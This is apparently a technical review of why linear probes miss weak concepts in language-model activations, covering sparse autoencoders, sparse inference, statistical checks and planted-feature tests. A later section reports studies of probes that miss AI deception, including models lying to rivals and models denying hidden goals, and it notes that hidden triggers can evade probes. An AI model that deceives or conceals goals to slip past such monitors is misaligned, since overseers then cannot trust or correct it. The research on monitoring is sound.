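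Neither replacement helped much. Recovery scores were about 0.15 to 0.4 with the original encoder and with both versions of FISTA. When FISTA used a dictionary learned without an SAE, scores were about 0.75 to 0.95, and with the true dictionary they were nearly perfect. Since the same solver succeeds with better dictionaries, the SAE's dictionary must be limiting recovery.

A comparison of the learned directions with the true ones confirmed this. With 5,000 features, the average cosine was only about 0.2 to 0.35, both for SAEs and for the dictionary learned with FISTA. Correcting the lengths of the directions made no difference. One design did well on smaller problems. The TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, reached an average cosine of 0.93 with 100 features.

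How much interference the solver removes depends on how closely its entries' directions match the true ones. Suppose it picks the right entry for each active feature in the running example, but each entry's direction has a cosine of *c* with the true one. Subtracting the best multiple of the entry leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of that feature's squared length. With a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the interference remains, and a probe along the target's direction would have an AUC above 0.9 instead of 0.75. With a cosine of 0.3, 91% remains and the AUC barely changes.

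With 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, a standard SAE's encoder activated about 120 entries, of which fewer than 1% were correct. Changing the strength of FISTA's penalty produced modest gains over some encoders, for example from 0.25 to 0.4.

A poor encoder may also have caused the poor dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that training adjusts the directions according to which features the encoder reports as active. If the encoder reports the wrong features, training adjusts the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder after training can't undo this, so the swap shows which part of the finished SAE is at fault but not what caused the fault.

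### Results on language models

The real-model tests in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* used eight text-classification datasets, for tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the sentiment of a product review. The researchers trained dictionaries with 16,384 directions on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained a classifier on the values each method estimated. The averages below are from the corrected version of their table.

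| Method | Average accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA with a learned dictionary | 95.79% | 0.06 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 95.62% | 0.04 |
| TopK SAE | 94.63% | 0.05 |

FISTA was 0.17 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe. It was ahead on six of the eight datasets, by at most 0.38 points, and slightly behind on computer code and language identification. On a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, while the probe and the SAE both scored 92.21%.

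FISTA's lead over the SAE is clearer, at 1.2 points on average, which gives researchers who want to use a dictionary some reason to solve for the feature values. But these results give little reason to expect sparse inference to find concepts that a linear probe misses. The linear probe was already right about 95% of the time, so the datasets contain few weak or hidden concepts.

The real-model tests also did not include new combinations of concepts, which had produced the largest differences in the synthetic experiments. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

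### Autoencoders that iterate

Several research groups have built iterative inference into the SAE, so that the dictionary and the solver train together. One approach is based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that repeatedly finds the feature direction with the largest reading on the residual and subtracts that feature's contribution. In the three-feature example, it would select the second feature first, with a value of 0.85, and then the target, with a value of 0.225.

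Costa, Fel and colleagues describe such an autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same design. On four vision models, the autoencoder explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active entries. In a synthetic test with parent and child features, two standard designs showed absorption, while matching pursuit recovered the hierarchy as long as features at the same level did not overlap too much.

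Unlike ISTA and FISTA, basic matching pursuit has no step that lowers a value it set too high or drops a feature it selected wrongly. If two features overlap positively, the value it gives the first one it selects includes part of the other's contribution. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee the best overall solution and may be brittle under extreme noise.

Vompa proposes a design that can correct such mistakes. It starts from the output of a TopK SAE, updates all the values using the residual, and keeps only the largest ones after each update. He compared it with TopK and matching pursuit on CLIP, which represents images and text, and on the language model Qwen3-4B. Each SAE used at most 32 active entries. The table shows the share of variance they explained and how much the model's loss rose when he replaced its activations with the SAEs' reconstructions.

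| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| Vompa's design, 4 updates | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| Vompa's design, 16 updates | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

Iteration clearly helped on CLIP. On Qwen, Vompa's design made almost no difference with 4 updates and did worse than TopK with 16, while matching pursuit more than halved the rise in loss. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large feature values in Qwen, which matching pursuit subtracts before they can distort the estimates of smaller features.

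All the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen, probably because a few extreme values account for most of it, so we can learn little about weak features from this figure. Neither Vompa nor Costa and colleagues tested whether their designs improve detection of a named concept in a language model.

Vafaii and colleagues ran such a test with an iterative design called BeFOND. They also proved a limit on encoders that don't iterate. Suppose two features have overlapping directions that aren't parallel, each feature is present or absent at random, and the activation contains normally distributed noise. Then no function of a single linear reading can give the exact probability that one of the features is present. The proof also applies to a linear probe, whatever curve converts its score into a probability.

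Their example is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. A wet roof is evidence of rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely, by an amount that depends on how wet the lawn is. A single reading combines roof and lawn with fixed weights, so it can't reproduce this dependence. BeFOND handles it by letting each active feature suppress others whose directions overlap positively with its own.

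BeFOND also addresses the slow learning of rare features. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature that occurs a hundredth as often as another gets updates that are, on average, a hundredth as large for the same error in its direction. BeFOND's learning rule compensates for this, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that the compensation is exact in a simplified case where the inferred feature values are fixed and the model's assumed frequencies match them. On synthetic data with known features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of them better than the other designs they tested.

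One test on Gemma-2-2B used the single best dictionary entry for each of the 113 classification tasks from the earlier comparison of SAE probes. With 524,000 entries in the dictionary, BeFOND averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of text. The gap was smaller with five entries per task, and the ranking by AUC varied with dictionary size. Another iterative method with a conventional learning rule reached only 75.1%, so iteration alone doesn't explain the gain. The test did not include a linear probe on the full activation.

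### The cost per input

For each activation from Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe needs 2,304 multiplications, one per dimension, and a one-pass encoder with 16,384 entries needs about 38 million. Each FISTA step needs about twice as many as the encoder, because it both rebuilds the activation and computes how well each entry matches the residual. The 200 steps that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used take about 15 billion multiplications, several times as many as the model needs to process a token.

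A learned version of ISTA reduces compute by taking 10 to 20 steps instead of 100 or more, but its parameters depend on training data, which may reintroduce the problem with new combinations of features. Vompa's design also reduces compute, with each update taking about as much as one pass through a TopK SAE.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the slowdown for orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates the values of all selected features each time it selects another. With a dictionary designed so that each direction uses only seven coordinates, the method was 2.6 times slower than a trained encoder and lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. With denser dictionaries, it was about 1,800 to 11,000 times slower.

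FISTA requires too much computation to run on every token in most monitoring systems. This is much less of a problem for a researcher who wants to know why a probe failed, because she can solve for the features on only a few thousand labelled inputs.

### When the dictionary lacks the target

Sparse inference can return only features in its dictionary. If we remove the target's direction from the dictionary in the three-feature example, the solver returns the second feature at 0.83 and nothing else. If the target were inactive in the input, the solver would return the second feature at 0.98. The only traces of the target are this lower value and a larger residual. A researcher who looks for a "target" entry finds none, just as she would if the network didn't represent the concept.

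An SAE's dictionary is likely to lack directions for the concepts that probes miss, because learning weak, rare features does little to reduce the training loss. Running the solver for more steps or using a better solver won't add the missing directions.

The residual may still be useful. Suppose the dictionary in the running example contains every feature except the target. The 100 active directions span only a tenth of the dimensions, so subtracting them removes nearly all the interference but leaves about 90% of the target's squared length. A linear probe trained on the residuals could then learn to detect the target from very few positive examples.

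Real dictionaries are much less complete. If they leave a quarter of the activation's variance unexplained, and the unexplained part still contains the target, the number of positive examples needed for a cosine of 0.7 falls from about 1,100 to about 280. Anthropic's classifier trained on reconstruction errors did no better than one trained on the activations, but the concept was easy to detect with either, so the result doesn't show whether residuals help detect a weak concept.

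## Testing whether interference explains a missed detection

An AUC near 0.5 has several possible causes besides interference. The network may not represent the concept, or may represent it in a form, layer or token that the probe doesn't read. The labels may be wrong, or the probe may have learned something else from its training set. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to find benchmark questions in a model's training data, cites a survey by Belinkov for the view that a negative result is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the result applies only to linear readouts at one extraction point. The evidence is even weaker when there are few positive examples, because more labels might make a linear probe work at that same point.

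### What each explanation predicts

If the concept is absent, no probe does better than chance, however many labels the researcher collects.

If the network encodes the concept nonlinearly, a linear probe soon stops improving, while a nonlinear probe with enough labels does better. Shi and colleagues describe days and months that lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, although they note that compressed one-dimensional features could produce the same shape. They also note that directions based on averages miss any property that changes only the spread of the activations. If positives are split evenly between 1 and −1 along some direction and negatives lie at 0, the difference of means is zero.

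A nonlinear probe can fail too. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers hidden behaviour with a trigger that approximates a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random ones. A flexible probe could memorise its training set but would do no better than chance on new inputs. This is a worst case, and the paper notes that nonlinear probes may succeed with simpler triggers.

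The concept may also be easier to detect at another layer. Hai and Li trained probes for demographic attributes on every layer of two small models. When only three sentences in ten carried a demographic marker, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.06. In five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second, probably because these attributes depend on particular words. More abstract concepts may appear in later layers.

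Wrong labels limit the measured score. If a quarter of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a quarter of those labelled negative are really positive, a perfect probe gets an AUC of 0.75. In the running example, interference alone produces the same AUC, even though the labels are correct and the direction is known.

In a confounded training set, another property correlates with the concept, and the probe learns that property instead. Hai and Li made gender labels correlate with whether a sentence described a profession or a trait. On balanced test data, the AUC fell from 0.699 without the correlation to 0.615 with the strongest one. They used a single random draw for each intermediate level, so the experiment shows an overall loss but not how the loss grows with the correlation.

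If interference comes from many small overlaps, the probe's learning curve should rise slowly, and the probe should miss positives whose background features lower its reading. If the interference comes from a dominant direction, whitening should also help. The table compares these patterns.

| Explanation | Learning curve | Gain from whitening | Gap to a nonlinear probe | Where misses fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
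| Concept absent | Flat at 0.5 | None | None | On all kinds of positives |
| Nonlinear encoding | Levels off early | Little | Large, with enough labels | On particular values or combinations |
| Other layer or token | Low here, higher elsewhere | Little | Small | On most positives at this site |
| Wrong labels | Levels off below 1 | Little | Small | On inputs whose labels reviewers dispute |
| Confounded training set | Good on similar data, poor on new data | Varies | Small on new data | On positives without the confound |
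| Interference, dominant direction | Rises slowly | Large for a target mostly outside that direction | Small | On inputs with extreme values along that direction |
| Interference, many small overlaps | Rises slowly | Little | Small with few labels | On positives with unfavourable background features |

With few positives, some of these patterns are indistinguishable. In the running example, the expected AUC is 0.56 with 50 training positives, 0.58 with 100 and 0.60 with 200. An AUC measured on a test set with 50 positives has a standard error of about 0.04, so a researcher couldn't tell this slow rise from no rise.

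### Checks in order of cost

The following order starts with checks that need no new data or computation, and leaves the collection of new positives until last.

1. **Compare the AUC with chance.** If scores are unrelated to labels, the AUC has a standard deviation of √((*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1)/(12*n*₊*n*₋)), where the counts refer to the test set. For 50 positives and 10,000 negatives, this is 0.041. Hai and Li multiply it by 1.4 because cross-validation adds variation, so an AUC must exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. When they treated five repeats of cross-validation on the same data as independent, they got false detections in 22% to 37% of simulations.
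2. **Read the missed positives and some high-scoring negatives.** This can reveal wrong labels. It can also reveal a feature narrower than the concept. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, high precision with low recall may mean that the probe has found something like "French noun" instead of "French".
3. **Try other layers and tokens.** Each extra site is another chance of a lucky score. For an absent concept and ten effectively independent sites, the best AUC would average about 0.59 in the example above. The researcher therefore needs separate data to confirm the site she picks.
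4. **Change the negatives and the data source.** If the score depends heavily on which negatives she uses, the probe may have learned a property that merely accompanies the concept.
5. **Compare a whitened probe with an unwhitened one.** A clear gain suggests a dominant direction.
6. **Plant an artificial feature in the stored activations.** This shows how strong a feature would have to be for the same procedure to find it.
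7. **Train a small nonlinear probe.** With few labels, its failure means little.
8. **Place the same positive in different contexts.** This takes new inputs but tests interference more directly than the earlier checks.
9. **Collect more positives and extend the learning curve.** This takes the most work, but it can separate a slow rise from a flat line.

### Varying the background

For the eighth check, a researcher inserts the same mention of the concept into many different passages and runs each passage through the network with and without the mention. The probe's reading without the mention measures the background, and the rise when she adds the mention measures the signal.

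In the running example, with a probe along the target's direction, the mention raises the reading by 0.3 in every passage. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe therefore catches the mention only in passages that would score above 0.44 without it. If interference causes the misses, the reading without the mention should predict which mentions the probe catches, and the rise should stay about the same across passages. If the rise disappears in some passages, the network is representing the mention more weakly there, or not at all. The two causes are harder to separate in a real network, because the mention can change how the network processes the rest of the passage.

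Such pairs can also improve the probe's direction, because the features that both versions share cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose the two versions share 90 of their 100 background features. With 50 pairs, the difference of means has a cosine of 0.43 with the target, compared with 0.21 for 50 unrelated positives and many negatives. On ordinary text, the AUC rises from 0.56 to 0.61. If pairs help much more than the same number of unrelated examples, background features were probably corrupting the learned direction.

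A researcher with a good dictionary of features can predict which positives a probe will miss before looking at the misses. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) calculates interference from the angles between feature directions and uses it to rank combinations of concepts by how likely a language model is to make errors on them. It focuses on the most damaging feature in each combination. The paper is about the model's own errors, but a researcher could rank positives the same way and check whether the probe misses those with the most predicted interference.

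She could also subtract the interfering features from every activation, reset the threshold and measure recall again. In the running example with a known direction, removing half of the interference variance would raise recall from 8% to 16% at a 1% false-positive rate. As a control, she should subtract equally active features that barely overlap with the probe vector, which should leave recall almost unchanged.

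### Results that count against interference

An AUC far below 0.5 is hard to explain by interference from unrelated features, because such interference mixes positives and negatives and pulls the AUC towards 0.5. A strongly reversed ranking means the probe's score depends on something that correlates positively with the concept in one dataset and negatively in the other.

If the probe's readings on negatives vary much less than the expected signal, background features can't be hiding that signal at the time of reading, although they could still have distorted the direction the probe learned. Interference is also an unlikely cause if the probe detects planted features of the expected strength in the same activations, or if the learning curve stays flat well beyond the number of positives needed to learn a feature of that strength.

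Several other results are ambiguous. A better score at another layer may mean that the network stores the concept more strongly there or that fewer features interfere. If whitening does not improve the score, a dominant interfering direction is less likely, but many small overlaps could still be the cause. If a nonlinear probe does no better, the concept may equally well be absent or obscured by interference, because ordinary nonlinear probes are not designed to identify and subtract the background features.

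### The planted-feature test

Chemists test an instrument's sensitivity by adding a known amount of a substance to a blank sample. A researcher can do the same with a probe:

1. Choose a random direction of length 1 and a strength *a*.
2. From the stored negatives, pick as many activations as there are real positives, and add *a* times the direction to each one.
3. Treat these as positives and repeat the whole original procedure, including preprocessing, cross-validation and any choice of layer.
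4. Record the AUC and the recall at the chosen false-positive rate.
5. Repeat with many directions at each strength, including zero.
6. Plot both measures against strength.

The runs at zero strength show the scores that chance alone produces. The detection limit is the smallest strength at which, say, 95% of runs score above a level that only 5% of the zero-strength runs exceed. The test doesn't require new labels or further runs of the network, and it accounts for complications that formulas ignore, such as unequal variances and the exact training method. In simulations by Hai and Li, trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times as many marked examples as the theoretical limit for an ideal probe.

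The main weakness of the test is that a network may not place real features along random directions. In the earlier example, the dominant direction has a variance of 100. If a real target has a cosine of 0.1 with that direction, its reading has a variance of 1.1. A feature planted along a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.03, so its reading has a variance of only 0.2. If the probe uses each feature's own direction, the real target must be about 2.3 times as strong as the planted one to be equally easy to detect, so the test would overstate the probe's sensitivity.

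The error can also go the other way, because a real concept may be easier to detect than a planted direction. Training may place a feature where the features that usually occur with it don't interfere, as in the toy models, or where they raise its reading. A real concept may also involve many features at once, as spam does.

Networks treat random directions differently from meaningful ones. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added vectors to a model's activations and measured the change in the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked about an injection. Concept vectors raised this probability by 21.1 percentage points on average, but random vectors of the same length raised it by only 0.24 points. The experiment measured the model's own answers, so it doesn't show that random vectors are harder to read with a probe. But it suggests that random directions are poor substitutes for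 concepts wherever the network has to process them.

A more realistic version would weaken a known concept instead of planting a random direction. The researcher takes a concept that the probe finds easily and subtracts part of its average contribution from each positive example, until the probe no longer finds it. This keeps the concept's real position among the other features. But the test can only use concepts that were easy to find, and hidden concepts may lie in less favourable positions.

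### Published tests with known signals

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, nine numbered sentences and added the same known vector to every token of one sentence. Half of the vectors were random and half were concept directions. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the last token's activations at a later layer to identify the altered sentence. Chance accuracy was 11.1%.

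When they added vectors four times as long as a typical activation at the first layer, the probe was 99.1% accurate on the finished base model and 37.2% accurate on the same network before any training. Relative to the activation, these vectors were over 100 times as strong as the target in the running example. The network also had to carry a trace of the vector to another layer and token, so the result depends on how well the network transmits that trace as well as on the probe's sensitivity. The experiment shows that planting directions in a language model is practical, but it was designed to study what models can report about themselves, not how weak a concept a probe can detect.

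*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) tested whether 15 measurements of a small network during training could match it with a separately trained network that would respond similarly to a change in training. The measurements seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo runs did at least as well. To interpret this negative result, Truong added a known linear signal at increasing strength to find out what the method could detect.

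The method detected the added signal only when it was substantially stronger than the comparable signal already in the measurements, so it could have missed a signal of the original size. Truong still concludes that insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the negative result. Testing with an added signal supports a claim of absence only if the method's detection limit is below the signal strength the researcher expects.

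### Example: persons in a model of circuit design

Suppose a company trains a language model only on circuit designs, test logs and technical manuals, and wants to claim that the model has no concept of a person. The company's researchers find 50 passages that mention a person and many that don't. Assume the same 1,000 dimensions and 100 interfering features as in the running example.

There is a serious possibility that the model doesn't represent persons at all, since the toy models drop features that are rare and contribute little to the training task. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also warns that a probe for politicians trained against random tokens can't distinguish "politician" from "person". In this model's data, most mentions of persons probably occur in prose, such as comments or acknowledgements. If the negatives are mostly circuit code, the probe may learn to detect prose and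 only appear to detect persons. The negatives should therefore include prose about machines.

Suppose the cross-validated AUC with suitable negatives is 0.53, well within the range of chance. The sample-size formula gives the performance researchers should expect for features of different strengths.

| Strength of a person feature | Cosine | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
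| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.82 | above 0.999 | over 99% |

The probe reaches a cosine of 0.7 only at a feature strength of about 1.4. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate reaches 80% at roughly the same strength. If the researchers checked only whether the probe catches most mentions of people, they would learn little from a failure about any feature weaker than that.

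The AUC is more sensitive. Even with the extra variation from cross-validation, a feature of strength 0.6 would give a significant AUC in about 95% of such tests. An AUC of 0.53 is therefore good evidence against a feature of strength 1, which would typically give about 0.90, but poor evidence against one of strength 0.3. The researchers would need about 200 positives to detect a feature of strength 0.3 as reliably, and about 1,100 to build a good probe for it, with a cosine of 0.7 between the probe's direction and the feature's.

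In a real model, they couldn't express the limit as a strength relative to a typical active feature, because nobody knows how long such a feature's contribution is. They could instead give the length of the planted vector as a share of a typical activation's length. In this example, activations have a length of about 10, so a strength of 0.6 is 6%. The company could report the result like this:

With 50 passages that mention a person, a linear probe at layer 12 had an AUC of 0.53, which is consistent with chance. In the same activations, the procedure detected 95% of planted random directions whose length was at least 6% of a typical activation's length. This is evidence against a linear person feature of that size at this layer, if such a feature would be about as easy to detect as a random direction. It does not rule out weaker features, nonlinear encodings or features at other layers.

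Hai and Li recommend choosing the smallest effect of interest before an audit, then collecting enough data to detect it. If the company cares about person features with a strength of 0.3, the correct description of this result is "underpowered", not "no concept of persons".

### Studies of missed deception and social concepts

Several recent studies report that probes for deception miss many cases, and some test a cause. The clearest test is in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). A system prompt gave a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model had to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true value on conversations with allies only. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC at the final layer averaged 0.006 over three training runs of Gemma-2-9B. One could take this as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth.

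The labels explain the result. When the model talks to an ally, the true value and the expected answer are identical, so a probe trained only on these conversations can't learn which of the two to detect. When the model talks to a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that detects the expected answer ranks the true values in reverse. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, reached an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival activations.

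The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare the two probes using equal numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. But a shortage of examples would normally leave a probe with an AUC near 0.5, not near 0. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe learned its training task well enough to classify new conversations with allies perfectly, yet its AUC on conversations with rivals was 0.080. The secret value also appeared in the prompt, which makes it easier to store and recover than most deceptive intentions.

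Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can create apparent differences between conditions. Across 14 versions of the system prompt, retrained probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, while a fixed probe had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same activations.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute many probe failures to differences between kinds of deception. A single general probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, which favours the larger figure, but their synthetic experiments suggest that similar gains are possible when the kind of deception is known in advance. The choice of instructions for creating the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

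*Telling FIBS* (2026) found a similar contrast in models trained to have hidden goals. At a 2% false-positive rate, its probes caught 94% of false denials of a hidden goal in an "enterprise tier" setting (AUC 0.997), but only 2% of the model's denials of its own goal in a "free tier" setting (AUC 0.75). If interference added normally distributed noise with equal spread to both classes, an AUC of 0.75 would imply a recall of about 14%. The noise model in the running example therefore doesn't fit these misses well, but the comparison doesn't identify what caused them.

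*Beyond Liars' Bench* tests whether detecting deception requires a more expressive probe by comparing methods that range from a difference of means to nonlinear combinations of features. This comparison can reveal nonlinear encoding, but if all the probes fail, it can't distinguish a signal obscured by interference from one that is absent.

Among studies of social concepts, Hai and Li's work on demographic attributes is the closest to the example of persons. They had treated sentences without a demographic marker as neutral, but these sentences also carried social information, so an auditor would have been wrong to assume they contained no gender information. A probe trained to distinguish men from women, which had never seen these sentences, separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. A probe trained directly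 on the occupations reached an AUC of 1.000.

None of these studies isolates interference as the cause of a missed detection. To do that, a study would have to keep the concept, labels and layer fixed, change only the background features, and show that the misses change as predicted.

### The sceptical case

If interference caused many misses, methods designed to reduce it should often beat plain logistic regression, but in most published comparisons on language models they don't. Probes on SAE entries gave no average gain across 113 datasets, whitening without shrinkage usually lowered accuracy on text, and sparse inference added less than 0.2 percentage points.

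Nonlinear probes have a similar record. Hai and Li compared two of them with logistic regression in 72 combinations of model, attribute and share of marked sentences, with 300 examples each. A small neural network was better than logistic regression by more than 0.005 AUC in only four combinations, and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel in none. The median difference in AUC from logistic regression was −0.015 for the neural network and −0.068 for the support vector machine. Logistic regression detected the attribute in 69 combinations, the neural network in 53 and the support vector machine in 46. Hai and Li's formula, which has no separate term for interference, predicted how AUC changed with the share of marked sentences to within 0.015 in the median case.

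They also simulated interference directly, with one unrelated factor whose direction overlapped with the target's. A probe fixed to the target's direction became much less accurate as the overlap grew. A trained probe instead learned a direction tilted away from the unrelated factor and came within 0.005 AUC of the best possible result. With enough data, one interfering direction is therefore not a serious problem for logistic regression.

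However, most of these comparisons use concepts that are easy to detect. In Hai and Li's template sentences, the two groups were separated by 8 to 40 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 in the running example. Even heavy interference would barely affect a probe at such separations. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, the separation fell by roughly half, and for gender in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. For two normal distributions, a separation of 2.8 gives an AUC of 0.98, but the probe misses about 32% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate.

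The synthetic experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* showed that sparse inference also depends on accurate feature directions, which nobody has for a language model. Sparse inference's failure to clearly beat logistic regression may therefore mean that interference is rare, or that the method doesn't remove enough of it.
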